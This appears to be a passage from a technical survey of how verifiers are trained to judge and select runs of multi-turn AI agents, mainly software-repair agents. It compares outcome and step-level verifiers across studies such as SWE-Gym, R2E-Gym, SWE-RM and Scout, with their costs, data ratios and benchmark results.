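| Steps, each with a 95% success rate | Chance of completing the task, p | Chance that 16 attempts include both outcomes |
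|---|---|---|
| 14 | About 50% | Above 99.9% |
| 31 | About 20% | 97% |
| 76 | About 2% | 28% |

At p = 2%, it would take 174 attempts to get back to a 97% chance of seeing both outcomes. Researchers often drop such tasks instead. Gill and colleagues made ten attempts at each task and discarded those where all ten succeeded or all ten failed. A task with p = 2% would pass this filter only 18% of the time. The verifier is then trained mostly on tasks of medium difficulty, with few successes on the hardest ones.

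### One label for many actions

The outcome label applies to the whole trajectory, but a few actions may have decided the result. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which ones. In the failed run of the Django example, the model found the right file but then put the method in the wrong place. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) points out that DPO on whole trajectories gives every action the same supervision, whatever it contributed. The loss therefore lowers the probability of both the successful search and the faulty edit.

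With enough runs, much of this averages out. If a search appears equally often in successful and failed runs, the upward and downward updates for it roughly cancel, while the faulty edit appears mainly in failures. Long trajectories need more data because each has more irrelevant actions but still only one label. A classifier doesn't have to score each action, but it must also learn from one label per run which details of a long record matter.

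Assigning credit more precisely requires estimating how likely the agent is to succeed from each turn. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) contrasts methods that apply one number to the whole trajectory with those that use a value function to give each turn its own number. These values can be estimated by restarting the task several times from an intermediate point and counting the successes, but Yuan and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation and gives noisy estimates. Comparing actions taken in identical states avoids the restarts, but Liu and colleagues point out that states rarely recur in open-ended conversations.

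### The cost of another attempt

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 coding runs, which used 25.58 billion tokens in total. Each run averaged about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls. V-STaR trained its GSM8K verifier on roughly 359,000 labelled solutions. That many coding runs of the same average length would take about 153 billion tokens, plus the computing time to set up repositories and run tests.

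Best-of-k multiplies the number of tokens again when the system is in use. With 16 attempts at 426,000 tokens each, one software issue takes about 6.8 million tokens before the verifier runs. Bouchard and Chauhan likewise found that extra runs accounted for most of the cost of methods that compare several attempts. Having a small model judge whether the attempts agreed added only about $0.002 per task.

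### Actions that can't be undone

Best-of-k is impossible when an action can't be undone, such as buying plane tickets, however accurate the verifier is. Oh and colleagues mention costly bookings, database changes and irreversible commands. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that actions can be irreversible when the environment keeps its state.

Copies of the repository solve this problem for software, because the system can apply only the chosen patch to the real one. A conversation with a customer doesn't produce anything like a patch that can be applied afterward. Even if an agent rehearsed the conversation 16 times with a simulated user, the real customer might answer differently at the second turn, and the chosen trajectory would no longer apply.

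A verifier can still help by scoring a single attempt and passing it to a person if it looks doubtful. This requires a score with an absolute meaning, such as a classifier's estimate of the chance of success, because there are no other candidates to rank. The scoring also has to happen before the irreversible action to prevent harm. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only completed trajectories, so their results don't show whether stopping an agent partway would work.

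### What an extension must supply

To extend the V-STaR recipe to many turns, researchers need to supply:

1. An environment that they can copy or reset, with a reliable check of the end state.
2. Tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, so that attempts at the same task have different labels.
3. A verifier that can read a whole trajectory, including the observations, with a loss that covers only its verdict or the agent's own tokens.
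4. A score that doesn't fall just because a run is long or the environment's replies are hard to predict.
5. Enough labelled runs to show which actions matter, or a way to label individual turns.

Software repair meets the first requirement most easily because repositories are easy to copy and tests can check the result. For conversations, researchers also need a simulated user whose replies are realistic enough that a verifier trained on them still works with real people.

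## How well do verifiers trained on whole runs of coding agents work?

Software repair is the multi-turn task most like the single-turn problems in V-STaR, because researchers can reset the repository for every attempt and label the result with tests. They keep the code in a container with everything it needs to run. In SWE-bench-style benchmarks, an attempt counts as correct only if it passes all the tests, including some that failed on the buggy code and others that already passed.

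Building the containers takes the most work. SWE-bench came with about 19,000 training tasks but no environments that could run their code, so nobody could label new attempts at them. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) supplied 2,438 runnable tasks from 11 Python projects. Setting them up took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time, and the containers fill six terabytes.

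### SWE-Gym: the recipe applied to agents

Pan and colleagues first needed an agent that sometimes succeeded, so they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 491 successful trajectories, averaging about 19 turns, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%.

The verifier reads the issue, the whole trajectory and the final code changes, and answers YES or NO. Its training data contained 443 successful and 443 failed trajectories from the two stronger models, and 875 of each from the fine-tuned agent itself, for 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures in total.

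With eight attempts per issue, best-of-8 was 29.8% and pass@8 was 37.8%. With 16 attempts, the figures were 32.0% and 42.8%. In both cases the verifier recovered about half of the possible gain over a single attempt, which is still a respectable result for a verifier, although the scores are out of date because agents now solve over 75% of these issues on the first attempt.

The 29.8% result came from LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights gave 27.2%. Pan and colleagues suggest that LoRA limits how much training can change the model, which makes sense with only 2,636 examples.

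The agent's own successful runs were useful for training the verifier but not the agent. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 868 of these runs together with the original 491, its score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. In V-STaR, the same kind of training had improved the generator. One possible reason for the difference is that a successful run can still contain many clumsy or pointless actions, which fine-tuning teaches the agent to imitate. A verifier learns only to judge whether a run succeeded, so a run with such actions is still a good training example for it.

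Another experiment in the same paper is closer to V-STaR. It used MoatlessTools, software that keeps runs short by leading the model through a fixed workflow. In each of two rounds, the team sampled 30 attempts at each of 230 easier tasks and fine-tuned the agent on its successes. They then trained verifiers on the second round's attempts. Fine-tuning raised the 32-billion-parameter agent's score on SWE-bench Lite only from 19.0% to 19.7%, but choosing among eight attempts with a verifier of the same size raised it to 26.3%. The 7-billion-parameter agent rose from 7.0% to 10.0% with fine-tuning and to 13.3% with its verifier, though using more than four candidates brought no further gain.

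### R2E-Gym: adding generated tests

The benchmark's tests aren't available when an agent works on a new bug, but a model can write other tests. In *R2E-Gym* (April 2025), Jain, Singh and colleagues trained one model to write tests and another to judge trajectories, then combined the two.

Training tasks can also be built from code changes in project histories, without relying on issues written by people. A model writes the bug report, along with tests where none exist. Agents trained on 400 trajectories from such tasks solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% for agents trained on real issues. The full collection has over 8,100 tasks.

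The 32-billion-parameter agent solved 34.4% of the issues on one attempt, and at least one of 26 attempts succeeded on 64.4%. Using a 14-billion-parameter YES/NO verifier to choose among the 26 attempts solved 42.8%. Using the generated tests with the project's existing tests solved 43.7%. Combining the verifier with the tests solved 51.0%, which is 55% of the possible gain over one attempt, compared with 28% for the verifier alone.

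The two methods have different weaknesses. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches, so many candidates tied. Some tests never reproduced the bug, and others failed even on a correct repair. The verifier rarely produces ties, but it doesn't run the code. The combined score for a candidate is

score = number of generated tests passed + verifier's score

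and only the n candidates that the verifier scores highest are eligible. Among those, a candidate gets credit for generated tests only if no other candidate passes more of the project's existing tests.

Suppose three candidates do equally well on the existing tests. A and B each pass eight generated tests, with verifier scores of 0.9 and 0.4. C passes nine, but its verifier score of 0.05 puts it outside the top n, so it is excluded. Adding tests passed to verifier score gives A 8.9 and B 8.4, so A wins. Because the verifier's score is never more than 1, it mostly settles ties, but the cut-off can also exclude a bad patch that scores well because of a faulty test.

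The table shows the success rate with 26 attempts when parts of the system are missing.

| Selection method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 42.8 |
| Verifier and existing tests | 47.4 |
| Verifier, existing tests, and tests written without exploring the repository | 48.8 |
| Full method without the top-n cut-off | 49.8 |
| Full method | 51.0 |

More than half of the improvement over the verifier alone comes from the project's existing tests, which don't require a trained test writer. Extra tests can also be a better use of computing time than extra attempts. Adding five attempts to the original 16 raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%. Adding five more runs of the test writer instead raised it to 49.3%, and those runs usually take much less computing time.

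Later work has kept this combination. *LatentSift* (2026) selects patches in four stages, with trained verifiers in the first and last. The paper compares several verifiers on the same fixed pools of candidates, which is fairer than comparing scores across papers with different agents.

### SWE-RM: a hundred thousand trajectories

Generated tests need a working container for every repository. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, December 2025) tested how well a verifier could do without running anything if it had far more training data. The team collected over 400,000 trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4, and trained a 30-billion-parameter YES/NO verifier on the roughly 100,000 that were usable. When the verifier chose among 32 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, the share of issues solved rose from 51.6% to 62.0% for Flash and from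 67.0% to 74.6% for Max (38 more of the 500 issues).

Much of the gain depended on the verifier's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. A trajectory that doesn't fit gets no score, so the verifier can't choose it even if it is correct.

| Context window (tokens) | Trajectories scored (%) | Best-of-32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5 | 66.8 |
| 32,000 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| 64,000 | 88.3 | 70.6 |
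| 128,000 | 99.5 | 73.0 |
| 256,000 | 100 | 74.4 |

SWE-Gym's verifier had a window of 32,000 tokens, which was enough for its short runs but would fit only one in eight of the runs here. The last step in the table is harder to explain, because it adds only 0.5% of the trajectories but seven solved issues. Some of that gain is probably noise.

Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could get worse at selection as the number of candidates grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain an unusual failed attempt that the verifier wrongly scores very high, and choosing that attempt leaves the issue unsolved. With more than 20,000 training trajectories, extra candidates generally helped. Increasing the training set from 25,000 to 100,000 trajectories improved selection little, but it made the scores better estimates of success. The calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 examples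 to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

Shum and colleagues then varied the ratio of correct to incorrect trajectories while keeping the total fixed.

| Correct to incorrect | Best-of-32, Flash (%) | Best-of-32, Max (%) | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 |
| 1:1 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 |
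| 1:2 | 61.0 | 69.4 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 |
| 1:4 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 |
| 1:8 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 |

They chose 2:1, which has the best AUC and calibration. The case for 2:1 is weak for selection, because the best ratio for Max was 1:4, there is no steady trend across ratios, and the standard error on a score near 70% with 500 issues is about two points.

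The effect on calibration is much larger. A verifier trained on eight failures for every success learns that success is rare, but Max succeeds about twice as often as it fails. Suppose this verifier gives a trajectory a score of 0.5, which means odds of 1 to 1. The training data set the starting odds at 1 to 8, so the evidence in the trajectory must have raised them eightfold. Starting from Max's odds of 2 to 1, the same evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Anyone who knows roughly how often the agent succeeds can make this correction after training, and it doesn't change how the trajectories are ranked.

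The source of the trajectories had a similarly mixed effect. The team compared on-policy data, off-policy data from Claude Sonnet 4, and a mixture of the two. The mixture gave the highest AUC for both agents, but in selection it did better than on-policy data for Flash (59.6% against 58.6%) and worse for Max (70.2% against 71.0%).

AUC is a poor predictor here of how well a verifier selects attempts. Shum and colleagues also tested SWE-Gym's verifier and one from DeepSWE, another open coding agent, on the same attempts.

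| Verifier | Context window (tokens) | Flash: AUC | Flash: best-of-32 (%) | Max: AUC | Max: best-of-32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pass@1) | – | – | 51.6 | – | 67.0 |
| SWE-Gym | 32,000 | 0.776 | 51.2 | 0.752 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE | 76,000 | 0.758 | 53.2 | 0.740 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM | 256,000 | 0.783 | 62.0 | 0.768 | 74.6 |

On Max, both older verifiers did worse than a random pick. Yet for Flash, SWE-Gym's AUC was only 0.007 below SWE-RM's, while its selections solved 54 fewer issues. The AUC here compares attempts at any two issues, so a verifier can get a high AUC just by recognising which issues are easy. Their shorter windows probably hurt the older verifiers too. (Good selection isn't a full test either: two verifiers with nearly equal selection gains led to very different results when Shum and colleagues used them as rewards in reinforcement learning.)

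### Verifiers that write before they judge

A YES/NO verifier has to judge a very long record in a single step. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, instead trained a 32-billion-parameter verifier to reason about the patch, write the report that the tests would produce, and then give a verdict of 1 or 0. The training examples came from real test runs, with equal numbers of passes and failures, and a larger model supplied the reasoning. With 4,000 training examples, learning to reason first raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

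With eight attempts per issue, this verifier raised their agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same task, R2E-Gym's verifier reached 59.4%, and one from OpenHands, a widely used agent framework, reached 59.6%.

The comparison is very uneven, though, because SWE-World's verifier receives the human-written repair, an analysis of the bug based on that repair, and the code of the benchmark's tests. A programmer with an unsolved bug has none of these. The 68.2% therefore shows how well the model can stand in for running the tests, but is weak evidence of how well it would choose among patches for a new bug. Even with this help, its verdicts were right only 75.4% of the time, slightly less often than those of GLM-4.7 with just a prompt (76.8%).

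The verifier is better suited to training, where the repair and the tests are already known but the code may be hard to run. Sun and colleagues gathered 16,550 tasks from 3,763 repositories without building a container for each, and used the verifier to label attempts.

In *SWE-Critix* (October 2026), Hu and Chong trained a verifier that also explains its verdict but isn't shown a reference repair. They used about 119,000 trajectories from one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B. For about 10,000 of these, GPT-5.5 compared a success and a failure on the same issue and explained what made the difference. The verifier, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, first learned to imitate these explanations. They then trained it on the other trajectories with reinforcement learning, using a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

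The table gives results on 43,445 trajectories from other issues. The first row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the share of these trajectories that succeeded.

| Verifier | Accuracy (%) | Successes accepted (%) | Failures rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers YES | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3 before training | 57 | 85 | 0.3 |
| After imitating explanations | 66 | 67 | 62 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78 | 85 | 64 |

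The rise from 57% to 78% looks less impressive next to the first row, which shows that before training the model almost never rejected a failed run and a tenth of its answers were unreadable. After training, it still accepted more than a third of the failed runs. On the tasks from R2E-Gym, it was right 62% of the time, whereas always answering YES would have been right 68% of the time. Hu and Chong haven't yet tested it on choosing among attempts.

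Training it also took a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning took 533 hours on 128 processors, while SWE-RM needed about 20 hours on four machines with H100 chips. The hardware differs and the two papers measure different things, so this isn't a direct comparison, but there is no evidence so far that the explanations lead to better selection.

### Checklists written for each repository

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, released in January 2026, split the judgement into small questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist, usually with more than 20 items, before seeing any candidate patch. GPT-5 then marks each item as met or not met. With sᵢ as 1 or 0 for item i, and wᵢ as its importance from 1 to 3, the patch's score is

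S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A checklist item might require a particular new method in a particular class. Checklists written from the bug report alone were vaguer, with items such as whether a patch changed the right part of the parser. These vaguer checklists lowered the success rate by 4.0 points for one agent and 1.4 points for the other.

The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved when each method chose among 16 attempts.

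| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch written by Claude | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5 judging each patch directly | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Checklist | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect selection | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The checklists recovered 63% and 56% of the possible gain, but they relied on models much stronger than the agents being judged. A checklist and 16 gradings cost about $0.29 per issue, while having Claude write its own patch cost $0.64. Someone who can pay for Claude might have it fix the bug instead, unless they need the checklist for something else, such as training a cheaper agent.

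Raghavendra and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, to write checklists by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of Claude's checklist-writing runs. Separately, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B as a YES/NO verifier on 4,696 patches with outcome labels. Selecting patches with the checklist writer worked substantially better. This challenges the V-STaR approach, because the better model learned from a teacher's checklists without outcome labels. But the YES/NO verifier was trained on few examples compared with SWE-RM and was given only the patch. The checklists also need a judge to apply them, usually GPT-5 in the paper.

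The checklists can also catch problems that tests miss. When a patch passed the tests but failed a checklist item, GPT-5 classed the item as useful 54% of the time, often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual input. The other 46% of these items were mostly redundant or too strict about how to write the fix.

### Where the studies agree on training data

The studies agree most on spreading the data across many tasks. If researchers keep every success, easy tasks dominate the data. Pan and colleagues allowed at most two successes per task in the MoatlessTools experiment, and Hu and Chong drew successes from each issue in turn. Shum and colleagues dropped issues that no attempt had solved, partly because these issues often have unfair tests.

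Mixing trajectories from several agents is a sensible default, but the evidence for it is limited. In SWE-Gym, a verifier trained on the mixture reached about 27% at best-of-8, while one trained only on data from GPT-4o and Claude levelled off around 22%. A verifier trained only on the agent's own data fell in between. The mixture may have helped partly because it was larger. SWE-RM found that mixing clearly improved AUC but did not improve selection with its stronger agent.

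Verifiers are commonly trained on equal numbers of successful and failed runs, as in SWE-Gym, SWE-World and SWE-Critix, but this is mostly a convention. Of the studies discussed here, only SWE-RM compares different ratios in detail, and its selection results hardly depend on the ratio.

The amount of training data a verifier needs seems to vary with the agent. SWE-Gym's verifier was trained on only 2,636 trajectories, and its results improved steadily as the number of candidates rose to 16. With that much training data, SWE-RM's verifier could get worse as candidates were added. However, SWE-Gym's runs were shorter, and two-thirds of the successful runs in its training data came from the same agent that its verifier judged.

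The studies disagree about how much of a run the verifier should be given. When Jain and colleagues gave R2E-Gym's verifier only the final patch, its best-of-26 score fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. Raghavendra and colleagues left out the rest of the trajectory because an agent's confident commentary can sway a judge. Both groups found that combining a verifier with generated tests worked better than using either alone.

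### How much room is left?

Strong agents now solve about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified on one attempt, which leaves less room for a verifier to improve their results. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, October 2026) measured that room for two such agents, with three attempts per issue. It used the prompted verifier of Kwok and colleagues, with each agent's own model as the judge.

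| Agent | One attempt (%) | Selected from three (%) | Pass@3 (%) | Cost relative to one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 82.2 | 3.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.6 | 74.3 | 80.6 | 4.2 times |

Perfect selection would solve about 34 more issues for MiniMax and 40 more for DeepSeek. The prompted verifier solved about two more for MiniMax and nine more for DeepSeek. MiniMax's gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it may be due to chance.

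With more attempts, more tasks would have at least one successful run for a verifier to pick. Kwok and colleagues pooled the runs of every agent on the public Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard and found a success for 88 of the 89 tasks (98.9%). Running that many agents on an ordinary task would be impractical, but the result shows that very few of these tasks are beyond all current agents.

Some of the remaining improvement may be impossible for any verifier to achieve. Shum and colleagues point out that tests taken from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the issue. If a test requires an exact error message that the issue never mentions, one of three good patches may pass by luck, and a verifier that reads only the issue and the patches cannot identify which one.

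Of the verifiers in these studies that were trained on whole trajectories, SWE-RM was paired with the strongest agent, which scored 67.0% on one attempt. With 32 attempts, SWE-RM raised that score by 7.6 points. With three attempts, a trained verifier that achieved half of the possible gain would add three or four points for MiniMax or DeepSeek, at three times the cost of a single run. Zou and colleagues instead used a small trained verifier that checks single actions while the agent is still working. It raised MiniMax to 77.2% and added only 9% to the cost of one run.

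## Is it better to judge each step or the whole run?

SWE-RM and most other verifiers for coding agents give one score to a finished run. The small verifier that Zou and colleagues used is a step verifier, which judges single actions. A step verifier can show where a run went wrong, and it can stop a bad command before the agent executes it. But labels for single actions are hard to get, because tests automatically label the whole run and not the 30 or so actions that led to the result.

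### Step labels in maths

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, made the best-known case for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition problems as right, wrong or neutral. The verifier they trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority voting.

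In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the human markers with repeated sampling. A model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer estimates the value of that point. Suppose 6 of 8 completions succeed from just before a step, but only 2 of 8 from just after it. The value falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step probably did damage. With only eight completions from each point, though, the standard error of the fall is about 0.22, so a fall of 0.2 could easily be chance.

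A simpler version of the method labels a step as good if at least one completion succeeds. In the example, the points before and after the step would both count as good, so the labels would not show the damage. With 16 completions, even a point from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time is labeled good 56% of the time.

Later work on maths confirms that step labels teach a verifier to find errors. In *StepWiser* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on labels from repeated completions scored 61.9 at finding the first wrong step, compared with 43.9 for one trained only on outcomes. The evidence favours step labels less clearly when the verifier has to choose among answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that adding outcome labels to a step verifier raised its average best-of-k accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.1% to 73.4%, and that a new way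 of combining the two reached 74.4%.

Judging a solution by its steps requires combining the step scores into one score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product of the scores for some verifiers and the minimum for others, following earlier work. The choice matters more for long runs. Twenty steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.67, about the same as four such steps and a bad one at 0.70. The minimum is 0.98 for the first run and 0.70 for the second. With 200 steps at 0.98, the product would be below 0.02, although no step looks bad.

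### Step scores for agents

An agent's action is harder to mark right or wrong than a line of algebra. An agent that clicks on the wrong page can go back, and a search that finds nothing may still rule something out. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, therefore score each action by its "promise", the probability that the agent will succeed from there, and its "progress", the change in promise since the previous action. In the example above, the promise after the bad step is 0.25 and the progress is −0.5. If Mₜ is the verifier's score after action t and Qₜ is the target, the loss for that action is

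loss = ½ (Mₜ − Qₜ)² + β [ (Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁) ]²

Progress is the difference between two promises, so the second term adds no new information, but it changes which errors are penalised most. Suppose the targets for the two promises are 0.75 and 0.25. If the verifier predicts 0.85 and 0.35, both scores are too high, but the predicted fall of 0.5 is correct, so the second term is zero. If it predicts 0.65 and 0.35, the errors are the same size, but the predicted fall is only 0.3, and the second term penalises this. Xi and colleagues found that results got worse without the second term.

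They also avoid repeated completions. They sample 16 complete attempts at each task and use the real outcome as the target for the last action. For earlier actions, the target mixes the outcome with the verifier's own predictions for the turns in between. With their setting of 0.95 per turn and no other discounting, the outcome makes up about 60% of the target for an action ten turns before the end.

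The team tested this on simulated shopping, a grid world and a crafting game, each with 90 to 100 test tasks. A Qwen2.5-3B agent explored several actions at each turn and kept the eight most promising partial runs. It solved 76.0% of the shopping tasks with AgentPRM and 57.0% with an outcome verifier, partly because an outcome verifier learns from finished runs and here had to score unfinished ones. This kind of search also requires copying the environment partway through a task, which is easy in a game.

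Another approach extracts step scores from a model trained only on outcomes. The scoring model that Liu and colleagues train with multi-turn DPO gives each action the score

r(aₜ) = β log [ π_φ(aₜ | history) / π_old(aₜ | history) ]

where π_φ is the scoring model and π_old is the agent before its latest update. These scores add up to the M-DPO score of the whole run, so they carry the same bias when the environment's replies depend on luck. Liu and colleagues use them only to train agents, not to choose among runs.

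*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores an agent's steps without training a scoring model, by comparing the agent's probabilities after reinforcement learning with those of its reference model. These scores predicted success and failure with a higher AUC than existing step verifiers or a prompted proprietary judge. If this result generalizes, anyone with both models already has a step verifier.

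### Marking the first mistake by hand

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people identify where agents go wrong in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 trajectories: 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 on software issues and 102 on biological data analysis from the BixBench benchmark. Software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200.

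A step counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent commits to something that changes the state of the task, as opposed to only reading a file.
2. The decision is wrong on the evidence available at the time, without hindsight.
3. It leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

An agent can make a mistake and still succeed if a later step undoes its effects. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. For the science runs, the annotators also saw suggestions from a language model, which may have made them agree more often.

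After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never noticed the mistake. Agents recovered in 72% of software runs, where failing tests often exposed the problem, but in only 19% of terminal runs. Noticing a mistake barely helped agents recover within either domain.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues describe this as errors spreading, but some clustering would appear even if one mistake didn't lead to another, because weak agents on hard tasks make more mistakes throughout.

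These labels have a more serious limitation for choosing among runs. About 43% of failed runs had no single mistake that annotators could mark, because the failure built up gradually. In software, 44% of solved runs contained a mistake, compared with 50% of failed ones. Combined with the recovery rate, these shares imply that agents solved 72% of the software tasks where they made a mistake and about 77% of those where they didn't. Even a perfect mistake detector would therefore be little help in identifying which software runs passed. Finding a mistake is much more informative for terminal tasks, where agents solved 19% of the tasks with a mistake and about 51% of those without one.

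### Can models find the mistake?

Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of the runs, with 44,341 steps, into a benchmark called TRAVERSE. They tested how well six frontier models could find the first mistake in each flawed run. The table shows how often each model identified the exact step and, for the longer tasks, how often it came within three steps.

| Judge | Software, exact (%) | Software, within 3 (%) | Terminal, exact (%) | Terminal, within 3 (%) | Science, exact (%) |
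|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 53.5 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 46.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 32.4 | 22.7 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 39.5 |

Every model found the first mistake in less than a third of the software runs and less than a third of the terminal runs. The science runs averaged about ten steps, which makes the search easier. A near miss may be good enough for a programmer debugging a run, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake in about half of the longer runs.

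The models did better at judging whether a run contained any mistake, but the scores make the improvement look larger than it is. The best F1 score on terminal runs was 88.2%, but three-quarters of those runs contained a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would score 85.7%. On software, the best judge scored 69.9%, and flagging every run would score 67.5%. The best judge beat this baseline by a wide margin only on science, where it scored 80.0% against 54.3%. The judges also made different kinds of errors. On software, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed runs but raised many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%.

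### Scout, a small verifier trained on the marks

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a step verifier based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct label for every step and had it write an analysis of the run, keeping only analyses whose verdicts matched all the labels. They first trained Scout to imitate these analyses on 1,904 software and terminal runs, then had it write its own and rewarded accurate verdicts.

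The reward needed care because about nine in ten steps are correct. Suppose a run has 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones. A verifier that calls every step correct gets all 27 right and misses all 3 mistakes, so the average of the two rates is 0.5. The team multiplied the rates instead, which brings this verifier's score down to 0. For a flawed run, the full reward is

reward = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

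where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout marks correct and R_i is the share of wrong steps that it marks wrong. If Scout catches two of the three mistakes and raises three false alarms, the product is 24/27 × 2/3, or 0.59, and the reward is about 0.71. The second term gives it something to learn from before it can find any mistakes.

On 258 held-out runs, Scout found the first mistake more accurately than the much larger frontier models. It could also find mistakes in science runs, although it hadn't trained on any. The team chose among finished runs using Scout's probability that the whole run was correct.

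| Benchmark | Single attempt (%) | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Chosen by Scout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 90.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6 | 75.8 | 78.0 |
| BixBench (science) | 50.1 | – | 53.2 |

The Terminal-Bench gain is remarkable for such a small verifier, though it amounts to only seven or eight of the 89 tasks. The SWE-bench gain is less impressive than it looks. The 75.6% in the table is Claude Opus 4.6's score, but Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% in one attempt, only six issues fewer than Scout's selections. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two gains to Scout's training data, which came mostly from terminal tasks. Another reason may be that mistakes are only weakly linked to failure in software runs.

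Scout was trained on runs from the same two benchmarks, so its training data may include other agents' attempts at some of the tasks it was tested on. The science result avoids this problem, and Scout gained 3.1 points there when choosing from 16 candidates per task. This suggests some real transfer, but much less than one might expect from the Terminal-Bench result.

The experiment also doesn't settle whether it is better to judge each step or the whole run, because Scout was trained on step labels but used a single score for each whole run to choose among runs. A direct test would train the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same runs with only a pass or fail label for each run, then compare it with Scout.

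### What step labels cost

Scout needed fewer than 2,000 labelled runs, but judging each step requires many more labels. The 2,416 software and terminal runs contain 74,739 steps, which would take one person about 1,250 hours to label at one minute per step. Rahman and colleagues used two annotators to find the first mistake in each run, though they saved work by starting from published traces that already had step labels. Whole-run verdicts also take a long time when no test exists. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, annotating and rechecking them took roughly 800 hours.

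Repeated completions replace that labour with computation, and the amount needed rises steeply with the length of the run. On average, about half of a run remains after any given turn, so eight completions from each of 31 turns use about as many tokens as 124 complete runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 426,000 tokens per coding run, and at that rate labelling one run would take about 53 million tokens. Each completion would also need a copy of the environment as it stood at the turn where the completion starts. On much shorter tasks, Xi and colleagues found that repeated completions took 1.9 to 2.8 times as many tokens as their own method and produced slightly worse verifiers.

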